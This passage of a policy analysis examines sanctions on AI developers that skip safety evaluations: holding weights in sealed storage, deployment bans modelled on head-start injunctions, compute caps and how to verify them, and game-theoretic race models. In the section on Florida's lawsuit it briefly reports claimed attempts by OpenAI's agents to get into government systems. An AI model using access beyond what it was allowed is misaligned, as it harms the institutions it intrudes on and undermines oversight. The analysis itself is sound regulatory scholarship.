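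Sealed storage would avoid some of these losses. The developer would give an encrypted copy of the weights to an independent custodian and destroy its own copies. Two or more parties, such as a court and a regulator, could each hold part of the key so that none could decrypt the weights alone. They would agree to decrypt them only for listed purposes, such as an appeal, an investigation or an approved experiment in a secure facility. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy demand weights from developers, so it is plausible that a government body could hold them.

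The main advantage of holding the weights instead of deleting them is that a court can reverse the decision. If the developer wins on appeal, or the model passes its delayed evaluation, the court can return the weights. The court can also adjust the penalty by choosing how long to hold them, which it can't do with deletion. If a developer commits a breach but its model may turn out to be safe, holding the weights seems clearly better than destroying them.

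But sealed storage doesn't solve the problem of hidden copies, and it creates one more copy for a thief to steal. The custodian would need security at least as good as the developer's, and enough chips to run the model when a court allows it. The developer would also keep asking for its property back, and a government might decide that a model too dangerous to sell was useful for its own purposes. If the weights could help someone cause mass deaths and no safeguard can make them safe, these risks may well outweigh the value of keeping them. A court could then give investigators a fixed period to finish their tests and have the custodian destroy the last copy in front of witnesses.

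## Deployment bans and orders to stop development

A court or regulator can also let the developer keep the weights but restrict what it does with them. It can delay a release, withdraw a released model, forbid internal use, or stop the developer from training new models. The first two are deployment bans, which keep a model off the market temporarily or permanently. All four orders slow the developer down, which makes them a more natural remedy for a head start than deletion.

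| Order | Part of the capability gain it reaches | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | The head start in the market, before the developer has used it | The weights and their use in research |
| Withdraw a released model | Future revenue and new customers | Money already earned, and use in research |
| Forbid internal use | The model's help in building its successor | Sales of the model, and lessons already learned |
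| Stop new training | The successor's early arrival | Sales of the current model and its use in research |

In the invented example, the developer has already released its model, so a court can't delay the release. A court order to withdraw the model won't undo the six weeks, but it can impose a later loss of about the same size.

### Head-start injunctions

Courts have long dealt with a similar problem in trade secret law. A company that misuses a rival's secret often reaches the market sooner than it would have by doing its own research. A head-start injunction bars the company from using the secret for about as long as the misuse saved it. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law. Under the Act, an injunction normally ends once the secret no longer exists, but a court can extend it for an "additional reasonable period of time" (quoted in Cundiff 2017,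 *Getting the Remedy Just Right*). The extension is meant to remove the commercial advantage that the wrongdoer would otherwise keep.

The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company* (1965). Mincom, a division of the company now called 3M, spent four years developing a tape recorder that ran at an unusually steady speed. The head of the project left in 1962, founded Winston Research with Mincom's former sales manager, and hired many of the technicians. Winston built an equally accurate machine in about 14 months. The trial court barred Winston from using Mincom's secret specifications for two years. Mincom sought a permanent ban, while Winston argued against any ban because Mincom's own sales would soon make the design public.

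The appeals court upheld the two-year ban. A permanent ban would have stopped engineers from using their skills, while no ban would have let Winston keep its head start over honest competitors. The court held that the ban should last roughly as long as an honest competitor would need to build a successful machine once the design was public. Winston's own 14 months seemed to the court "a fair measure" of that time. It accepted a longer ban, presumably because outsiders would need time to work out how the machine was built and because Winston had slowed Mincom down by hiring its key staff.

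The Ninth Circuit's *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co., Inc* (1974) applied the same approach to a case in which a manager had taken K-2's ski-making secrets to Head, a competitor. It approved bans of one year for one secret and two years for another, based on how long Head would have needed to develop its ski legitimately. But Head had already spent 27 months under a preliminary injunction, which the trial judge had apparently not taken into account, so the appeals court told the judge to decide whether those months had already removed Head's advantage. K-2 claimed that Head had disobeyed the injunction, which, if true, would have been a reason not to count those months.

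An AI regulator would face the same question if it suspended a model for testing and later sought a ban as a sanction. The weeks the model spent off the market should count toward the ban, as long as the developer complied with the suspension.

Oswald (2024) doubts that busy trial judges can routinely make such careful calculations, especially about something as hard to quantify as a trade secret. The time a developer saved by skipping an evaluation should usually be easier to calculate. The judges in the tape recorder case had to estimate how long an imaginary competitor would take to build a machine, whereas a developer will often have a schedule showing how many weeks it had set aside for testing.

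*Winston* also shows a limit on what a ban can cover. The trial court had forbidden the former employees to use their knowledge of "what not to do", meaning the mistakes Mincom had made during development. The appeals court removed this restriction because employees have a right to use their general skill and experience. Judges would probably be just as reluctant to stop AI researchers from using what they had learned from an early model.

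### How long a ban has to last

If a regulator were certain to catch the developer in the invented example, a six-week ban would be enough. The developer would gain six weeks at the start and lose six later, assuming that it loses $100 million in each banned week, the same amount it earned in each early week. At a detection probability of 25 percent, the ban has to last 24 weeks. It then costs the developer $2.4 billion, the same as the fine calculated with the multiplier.

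If a developer gains G by breaking the rules, is caught with probability p and loses c for each week of a ban, the ban has to last G/(pc) weeks.

| Detection probability | Cost of each banned week | Length of ban needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $100 million | 6 weeks |
| 50 percent | $100 million | 12 weeks |
| 25 percent | $100 million | 24 weeks |
| 25 percent | $60 million, because many customers switch to the developer's older model | 40 weeks |
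| 10 percent | $100 million | 60 weeks |

Trade secret law has no multiplier, so a judge who followed *Winston* would issue an injunction of about six weeks. The developer would still expect to make $450 million from the breach, as it would under ordinary disgorgement. A legislature would have to authorise the other 18 weeks as a penalty.

For a ban to have its full effect, the model also has to stay valuable for long enough. At $100 million a week, the model's assumed lifetime value of $5 billion runs out after 50 weeks. A 24-week ban would therefore have to start within 26 weeks of the release, which is very fast for a contested case. The 60-week ban in the last row is longer than the model's commercial life. Winston had less opportunity to profit before its ban began, because it finished its machine at about the time of the judgment. A regulator that takes a year to win its case would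 have to ban whatever model the developer is selling by then. That would be an effective sanction, but the release of that model may have broken no rule.

### The internal-use gap

A developer that can't sell a model can still use it for research unless the order says otherwise. It may do more research, because a ban frees the chips that were serving customers. Suppose those chips make research 10 percent faster during a 24-week ban. By the end, the developer's next model would be 2.4 weeks further along than without the ban. At $100 million a week, that progress is worth $240 million and reduces the cost of the ban to $2.16 billion. The breach would again be worth $60 million on average. But losing the revenue could slow research if the developer needed the money to buy more chips.

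A bigger problem arises if the next model is ready before the ban ends. If the developer could release it after 16 weeks, the last eight weeks of the ban would cost almost nothing. The ban would then cost $1.6 billion in total. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the expected cost would be $400 million, so the developer would still expect a net gain of $200 million. The order therefore has to cover successors for the full period, including those trained from scratch.

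Banning internal use deals with the research gain directly. Unlike a fine, it doesn't require the court to estimate how much the model speeds up research, which even METR could only place within a wide range. As shown earlier, starting to use a model internally six weeks early brings its successor forward by 6(1 − 1/s) weeks, where s is the speed-up. If a court then makes the developer go back to its old model for B weeks, the successor slips by B(1 − 1/s) weeks. A six-week ban therefore cancels the gain whatever the value of s.

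An internal ban works only if the developer is still building the successor and the banned model is still its best research tool. If the chance of detection is 25 percent, the internal ban also has to last 24 weeks. To verify compliance, an inspector would need access to the developer's logs and would have to check that nobody was running the model under another name.

An order to stop new training would apply to the successor without the court having to settle which model helped build it. If the breach brought the successor forward by three weeks, a three-week stop would cancel that gain. If the chance of detection were 25 percent, the stop would have to last 12 weeks to cancel the expected gain. The court would still need to know s to set the length. The developer could also use the time to prepare data and plan experiments, so a 12-week stop might delay the successor by much less than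 12 weeks. The delay could be the full 12 weeks if the training run was about to start and everything else was ready.

### European withdrawals and American emergency orders

Article 93 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, and as of early December the Commission doesn't appear to have publicly made such a request.

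The measure has to be necessary and appropriate. The Commission could probably keep a model off the market until the developer ran a missing evaluation, but it would have a weak basis for extending the ban by another 18 weeks as punishment. The power also covers only the European market. If Europe accounted for a fifth of the model's value, each week of the ban would cost the developer $20 million, and the ban would have to last 120 weeks to remove the expected gain. The developer could keep using the model internally during that time, since a withdrawal only takes it away from customers.

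Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. An order would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped the developer get around the restriction, which could include a cloud company. It would normally cover modified versions of the model, and it would also cover later models that the developer trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. If the old model had only written code for a successor, the order would probably not cover that successor unless the Secretary named it separately.

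The Secretary could use this power only against an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A skipped evaluation would not by itself justify an order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order at most 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding of risk. The Secretary would have to lift an order as soon as the danger had passed.

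These limits suit an emergency power, but they make it a poor way to take away a gain. If the model in the invented example passed its delayed evaluation, the Secretary would have to let it back on the market. Even a full 45-day suspension would cost the developer only about $640 million, or $160 million on average at the assumed detection probability.

The bill's penalty of up to $10 million a day for ignoring an emergency order may also be too low. A model worth $100 million a week brings in about $14 million a day, so a developer facing a single daily penalty would make more money by continuing to sell. But the bill also has stronger measures. A court would have to order compliance once the government showed a violation, and anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years.

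### Florida's request to stop OpenAI's development

On 28 September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI that would come close to an order to stop new training. *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that the injunction would forbid the company to develop AI models without independent safety mechanisms. It would also bar minors from using ChatGPT and prohibit OpenAI from giving the chatbot "human" attributes or advertising it as safe.

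The request is part of a lawsuit that Florida filed on 1 June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists the suit's legal grounds, including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and violations of the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Florida wants an injunction, civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages and disgorgement. The case was in federal court for part of the summer, until a judge returned it to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

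Florida argues that OpenAI's development should be stopped under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the public at large. In its motion, the state calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" (Slashdot, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026). It cites the Hugging Face attack, attempts by OpenAI's agents to get into Australian and American government systems, and OpenAI's own warnings. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the motion's claim that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

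OpenAI's public answer avoided the legal arguments. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, quote a spokesperson who said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It had recently announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. That announcement helps Florida's claim that a pause is feasible, but also lets OpenAI argue that a court order is unnecessary. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

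The injunction Florida seeks would let OpenAI resume once it had independent safeguards, so the length of the interruption would depend on how quickly OpenAI could set them up. Unlike the injunction against Winston, it would not be based on how much time the company saved by breaking a rule. Adults could keep using ChatGPT in the meantime, and OpenAI would keep whatever it had already gained unless the court took those gains away under the state's separate claim for disgorgement.

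The court may also hesitate to order a stop to training in other states, because the order would affect users far beyond Florida. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would probably not block the case, because the bill lets states enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. Nuisance is a general law, so this is another reason for Florida to rely on it.

### Customers, rivals and governments

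Like deletion, a ban hurts customers who did nothing wrong. A temporary ban hurts them less, because the model can return and they may be able to use an older model for a few months. But if the model has passed its delayed evaluation, a fine equal to what the ban would cost the developer would spare customers altogether.

A court could exempt existing customers or essential uses. FRONTIER Act orders, for example, could apply only to particular users, purposes or means of access. But exemptions would weaken the sanction. If exempt customers provided 30 percent of revenue, each banned week would cost the developer only $70 million, and the ban would have to last about 34 weeks. A better solution is to let those customers continue but make the developer hand over its profit from them. The *K-2* court confirmed that a judge can award both an injunction and money in a trade secret case.

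OpenAI's complaint about rules for one company is relevant to bans because rivals gain customers when a regulator bans a competitor's model. For the first six weeks of a 24-week ban this seems fair, since rivals that ran their evaluations lost business to the developer that didn't. Over the other 18 weeks, rivals gain more than they lost, and some customers may never return to the banned developer. The threat of losing them permanently makes the ban a stronger deterrent, but it also makes the developer's losses hard to predict. The result is worse if customers move to a developer that is more careless but hasn't yet been caught. Before starting a long ban, a regulator can reduce that risk by checking whether the main rivals have run the same evaluation.

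Of a developer's customers, governments may be the biggest obstacle to a ban, because they also decide whether to enforce it. In *Winston*, the trial court suspended part of its order so that interested government agencies could still have access to Winston's tape recorder, and the Ninth Circuit thought this helped make the injunction reasonable. A tape recorder is easy to exempt, but if a defence ministry or tax agency relied on a model every day, officials might prefer not to ban it at all.

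A developer that expects this will discount the threat. If it thinks the government is only 50 percent likely to impose a ban after catching it, the chance of punishment falls from 25 percent to 12.5 percent, and the ban has to last 48 weeks. A developer could also try to make a ban less likely by becoming indispensable to more agencies.

An exemption for government use, decided in advance, would remove much of the reason to drop the whole case, particularly if the developer had to give up its profit on those contracts. Agencies could also keep a second supplier ready. The FRONTIER Act would add some publicity by requiring the Secretary to notify Congress within three days of issuing an order and to publish a written reason for lifting one early. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice if the Secretary quietly decided not to issue an order.

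## Compute penalties

A compute penalty restricts or charges for the chips and processing time used to build models, whereas deletion and deployment bans apply to a finished model. The term can mean a fine based on the cost of training, a cap on the compute a developer may use, or an order to move compute from capability research (making models more powerful) to safety research. The fine takes money from the developer, while the cap and the reallocation order delay its work on more powerful models.

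### Fines based on the cost of training

Governor Newsom vetoed the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill would have allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute at average cloud prices, and up to 30 percent for later violations. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a late change limited these fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. A developer that skipped an evaluation and released a harmless model would probably have owed nothing.

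The first version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) had lower percentages but a larger base. It allowed penalties of up to 5 percent of the compute cost of all the developer's frontier models, or 15 percent for repeat violations, whether or not anyone was harmed. The developer would have calculated this cost itself and reported it once a year.

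Suppose the developer in the invented example has trained four models, each with the $300 million final run assumed earlier. For a first violation, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $30 million, and the New York bill would have allowed $60 million. Removing the expected gain would take a fine of $2.4 billion, eight times the cost of one final training run.

A legislature could raise the percentages, but training cost is a poor guide to the gain. Like a flat penalty, the fine doesn't rise with the length of the head start. A developer that trains cheaply, for example by distillation, pays less for the same head start. The fine's main advantage is that a court can calculate it from chip-hours and market prices without estimating what a six-week head start was worth.

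The version of the bill that the New York State Senate passed in June 2025 set maximums of $10 million and $30 million instead of percentages. These equal the old percentages for a developer that had spent $200 million on training compute, so the change lowered the maximum penalties for every developer that had spent more. An amendment in 2026 cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

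Officials mostly cited scope as their reason for weakening these bills. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) questioned whether a model's cost and computing power should determine if the law covers it, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She then had it rewritten to follow California's SB 53. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the compromise determined which companies the law covers by revenue instead of compute cost. California had cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns,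 according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The percentage was probably dropped because the laws became narrower, though none of the above confirms this directly. A fine based on a whole training run looks excessive for a missing document, and New York had also dropped the yearly cost report needed to calculate a percentage.

### How long a cap delays a developer

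Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, provides a way to estimate the effect of a cap. Gan models a developer that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, the developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and the period lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the developer uses a different share throughout, the length of the period follows from

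e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here x is the new research share and T is the number of months the period then takes. The original values are x₀ = 0.5 and T₀ = 18. The exponent ε measures how strongly research responds to compute. Gan sets it at 0.5, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. The monthly growth rate of research capacity is γ. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. With ε = 0.5, research capacity then doubles every 12 months, so γ is ln 2/12, or about 0.058.

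With these values, e^(γT₀) is 2^1.5, or 2.828. Halving the research share to 25 percent makes (x₀/x)^ε equal to 1.414, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.586. Solving for T gives 22.1 months. Losing half its research compute delays the developer by only 4.1 months, partly because extra compute has diminishing returns and partly because the developer has more chips by the time it does the later work.

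To find the cap that produces a given delay, rearrange the formula:

x = x₀ × [(e^(γT₀) − 1)/(e^(γT) − 1)]^(1/ε)

Six weeks is 1.38 months, so T is 19.38 and x is 0.5 × (1.828/2.063)², or about 39 percent. If the chance of detection is 25 percent, the delay needs to be 24 weeks (5.52 months), and the research share has to fall to about 20 percent for the whole period.

The equation behind Gan's formula also gives the effect of shorter, harsher orders.

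| Order | Needed for a six-week delay | Needed for a 24-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the research share for the whole period | From 50 to 39 percent | From 50 to 20 percent |
| Stop capability research at the start | 16 weeks | 54 weeks |
| Stop capability research from month 15 | 7 weeks | 28 weeks |
| Stop the growth of all compute at the start | 9 weeks | 39 weeks |

An early stop to research is a weak penalty because new chips keep arriving during the stop and help the developer catch up. Stopping the growth of compute works better, assuming growth later resumes at its old rate and the developer never makes up the missed deliveries.

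Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the results depend on compute growing smoothly and the developer devoting a constant share of it to research for 18 months. However, the cap for a six-week delay is not very sensitive to ε. It would be 42 percent if ε were 1 and 34 percent if ε were 0.25. A bigger uncertainty is how much the delay would cost the developer. A cap on research alone lets it use the freed chips to serve paying customers, and the extra revenue would offset some of the penalty.

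### Checking the cap

An inspector has to know how many chips the developer has, where they are and what they are running. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate visits to data centres as highly effective but invasive. Inspectors would compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with official records. They would also have to check that the machines work. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to hide that the real servers had gone to China.

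Chips can also be used to verify their own location. A server at a known location sends a chip a signal, and the time the chip takes to respond limits how far away it can be. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. This could confirm that a developer's declared chips are where the developer says they are, but it could not show what they are being used for.

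The best evidence for rented chips is the cloud company's records. SB 1047 would have required cloud operators to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and keep records for seven years. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity each provider supplies to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective.

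Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could reliably control chips at known sites. The inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result. If doubts remained, they could switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider legal or commercial obstacles, but a court order against one company would face fewer of these than the international agreements they have in mind.

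A cap on total compute is therefore feasible to check, at least for declared chips. A cap on research is much harder to check, because inspectors have to tell research from serving customers. Large training runs are fairly distinctive, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on detecting them. But AI agents that write research code use chips much as a chatbot answering customers does. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests automated review of code and of what the models are working on, and full-time auditors inside the company. The US nuclear regulator has similarly kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

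### Ways around the cap

A developer could evade a compute cap by renting chips through a reseller or having a separate company do the research. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have let courts hold affiliates jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability. Such a provision helps a state collect a fine, but a cap would need a broader rule that counts all compute used on the developer's behalf, whoever owns or rents it.

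Hidden data centres are a smaller problem for a cap on a well-known company's compute, but they still matter. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller companies that researchers have identified, but hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner.

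Some research needs very few chips. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Inspectors could not realistically find every group of eight chips. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer would still need a lot of compute to find out which ideas to use.

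Better algorithms could let a developer offset a cap without violating it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how distillation lets developers match a model's abilities with much less compute, and notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training. In Gan's model, a developer capped at 39 percent would lose no time if it made its research compute 27 percent more productive than it would have been without the cap. A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to look for such gains, and 27 percent over 18 months seems plausible. Cancelling the 24-week delay would take a 150 percent improvement.

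### Cutting a developer off from its suppliers

A regulator can also enforce a limit through the companies that sell chips. Denial orders under US export-control law are a precedent. They bar a company from receiving American goods and technology covered by the export rules, and the Commerce Department can punish anyone who supplies the company in breach of the order.

The best-known case involved ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2017 it admitted illegally sending American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The settlement included a seven-year denial order, which the US Commerce Department suspended as long as ZTE complied. In April 2018 the department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible and activated the order. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the order in July, after ZTE paid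 another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow.

The order hurt ZTE far more quickly than the fine had, but that also made it hard to sustain, and the government backed down after three months. The suspended order seems the most useful part of the precedent. A court could fine an AI developer and suspend a further order cutting off its chips, which would take effect only if the developer hid evidence or broke the terms of the judgment.

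Denial orders restrict exports, so they wouldn't stop an American developer from buying chips for a data centre in the United States. Congress would have to create a domestic version. The Commerce Department has already used its export powers against a frontier developer, but it restricted access to the company's models, not its supply of chips. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use two of its models, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

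### Moving compute to safety research

A court could make the developer use its chips for safety research instead of leaving them idle. Suppose it moves a quarter of the developer's compute from capability research to safety. In Gan's model, the capability share falls from 50 to 25 percent, which causes the 4.1-month delay calculated above, and the safety share rises from 5 to 30 percent. With six times the compute, safety knowledge grows only about 1.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns.

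The order has to specify which uses the compute is taken from. In Gan's model, when every developer must spend 25 percent of its compute on safety but capability research isn't limited, competing developers raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. Real developers wouldn't go that far, because they need the revenue from customers, which isn't part of the payoff in Gan's model. But they might still take much of the compute for safety from customers without reducing research.

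A developer would also have an incentive to stretch the definition of safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Even if a court requires the developer to spend the compute, it can't ensure that the research is good.

A court might do better to give the developer's computing time to outside researchers. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, and a judgment could require a developer to contribute to something similar. A developer can hand over computing time without spreading a dangerous capability, which isn't true of know-how or weights. Computing time also has a market price, but the court would still have to estimate the capability gain to decide how much to take.

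### Rivals' chips and safety budgets

One objection to compute penalties is that the freed chips may go to rivals. If a court caps a developer's total compute, the developer can lease out its idle machines. If a court stops the developer from buying chips, the manufacturer can sell them to another company.

Suppose three developers have equal amounts of compute, and the two rivals split the compute that the punished one can no longer use for research. Gan's model doesn't include such transfers, but its formula gives a rough idea of their effect. Each rival would finish the 18-month period about two and a half weeks sooner after a cut from 50 to 39 percent, and about six weeks sooner after a cut to 20 percent.

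The penalty is a stronger deterrent if rivals get the chips that the punished developer can't use, because the developer then falls further behind. But the most advanced AI also arrives earlier than it would have without the penalty, which is a serious drawback for a safety law. A court could forbid the developer to lease chips to other frontier developers. Stopping the manufacturer from selling new chips to rivals that have done nothing wrong would be much harder to justify. A cap that covers only capability research largely avoids the problem, because the developer can keep using its chips to serve customers.

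The other objection is that a developer short of compute may cut safety research first, since that work brings in little revenue. In Gan's scenario, safety research takes 5 percent of compute. Dropping it would recover nearly half of what the developer lost under the 39 percent cap, but would halve the growth of safety knowledge. Gan's model can't show whether a developer would do this, because it holds fixed the share of compute used for safety research.

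A court could exempt safety research from the cap and require a minimum number of chip-hours for it. The minimum should be a fixed number rather than a percentage, which would shrink along with the developer's total compute. The court would also need auditors who can tell safety research from capability research, or the developer could use the exemption to continue the work that the court meant to stop.

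## Whether losing the gain would slow a race

A developer may skip an evaluation more to beat its rivals to a much more powerful model than to gain six weeks of sales. Taking away the gain would slow that kind of race only if four conditions hold: developers are cutting safety because arriving first benefits them, the sanction removes that benefit, it takes effect before the lead becomes irreversible, and rivals face the same rule. Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from mathematical models, because no regulator has tried such a sanction on a frontier developer.

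### How much of the danger comes from the prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

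Suppose that n teams choose their safety levels without knowing how capable any of them is. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With three teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-third, and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. Halving e reduces it to 33 percent. This is the basic case for taking away the gain: if winning is worth less compared with losing, teams take fewer risks.

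The model assumes that teams want to win, so it can't show how much of real developers' risk-taking comes from the prize. Gan tries to separate two causes of risk-taking in the model used above to estimate the effect of a compute cap. One is the contest for commercial leadership, and the other is that each of three developers counts only a third of the danger its speed creates for the whole industry. A common rule that sets the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, removes both causes.

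| Case in Gan's model | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Each counts all the danger it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1 percent | About 37 months | 33 percent |
| No contest, but each still counts only a third of the danger | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
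| Common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers first count all the danger they add, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A developer that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large, so the prize tempts it much less once it counts all of the danger.

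The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second. Below about 12 percent, impatience and the uncounted danger are enough to explain the race in the model without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although these don't assume a race at full speed.

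The 75 percent and the 18 months are illustrative inputs, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half their compute into research. The calculation therefore shows only that developers who believed the danger was this high and still went this fast would need a very strong reason, such as the prize. It doesn't prove that real developers race for the prize. They might instead think the danger is low, and then taking away the prize would change less.

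There is some direct evidence that firms cut corners. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a growing number of reports that leading firms rush tests for dangerous capabilities. It also argues that fierce competition should encourage firms to prevent many ordinary accidents, because safety is often hard to separate from product quality. On this account, firms mainly neglect the rare catastrophic risks, which required evaluations are supposed to find.

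A race is not inevitable, even when arriving first is an advantage. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. An outcome is an equilibrium if neither firm gains by changing course alone. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. When the risk is high, the reverse is true. In between, both are equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

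If the risk is constant once a firm gets ahead of safety research, the boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research relative to a firm's top speed, α is how strongly a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how strongly that profit falls with its rival's capability. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A sanction that reduced α to 1.6 would lower them to 0.3 and 0.8, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a risk of 0.9. A sanction can therefore sometimes stop a race without removing the whole reward for speed.

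### Losing revenue or losing speed

The effect also depends on what the sanction takes. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, small earnings in each round and a large prize at the end. Developers that ignore safety move faster but risk a disaster, and a regulator may catch them in any round. A developer that is caught loses that round's earnings but keeps its speed and can still win the prize.

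This penalty resembles a fine or the disgorgement of revenue, and it has little effect in a short race. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the prize is worth 10,000 over 100 rounds and the market is worth 4 in each round. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer that avoids disaster averages about 152 per round if no one is checking. A 50 percent chance of detection reduces this by 1.2. Han and colleagues also considered taking the earnings from all later rounds after a detection. This didn't change the results for short races, but in long races, where regular earnings matter more than the prize, it worked as well as catching every unsafe round.

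*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a different sanction, in which the regulator slows a company caught acting unsafely to a fraction of a safe company's speed, so the sanctioned company may lose the race. This is much closer to taking away capability. It resembles a ban on internal use or a cap on research compute more than it resembles deletion, which slows a developer only until it has rebuilt the model.

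The next table applies both papers' payoff formulas to a race between two developers. Cheating makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60 percent risk of disaster. The figures are shares of the prize and leave out the small earnings and costs in each round. Both models average the prize over the length of the race, so winning 1.5 times as fast counts for 1.5 times as much.

| Sanction | Chance of detection | If the rival complies: comply / cheat | If the rival cheats: comply / cheat |
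|---|---|---|---|
| Lose the round's earnings | Any | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0 / 0.30 |
| Slowed to half the safe speed | 25 percent | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.17 / 0.29 |
| Stopped completely | 25 percent | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.25 / 0.28 |
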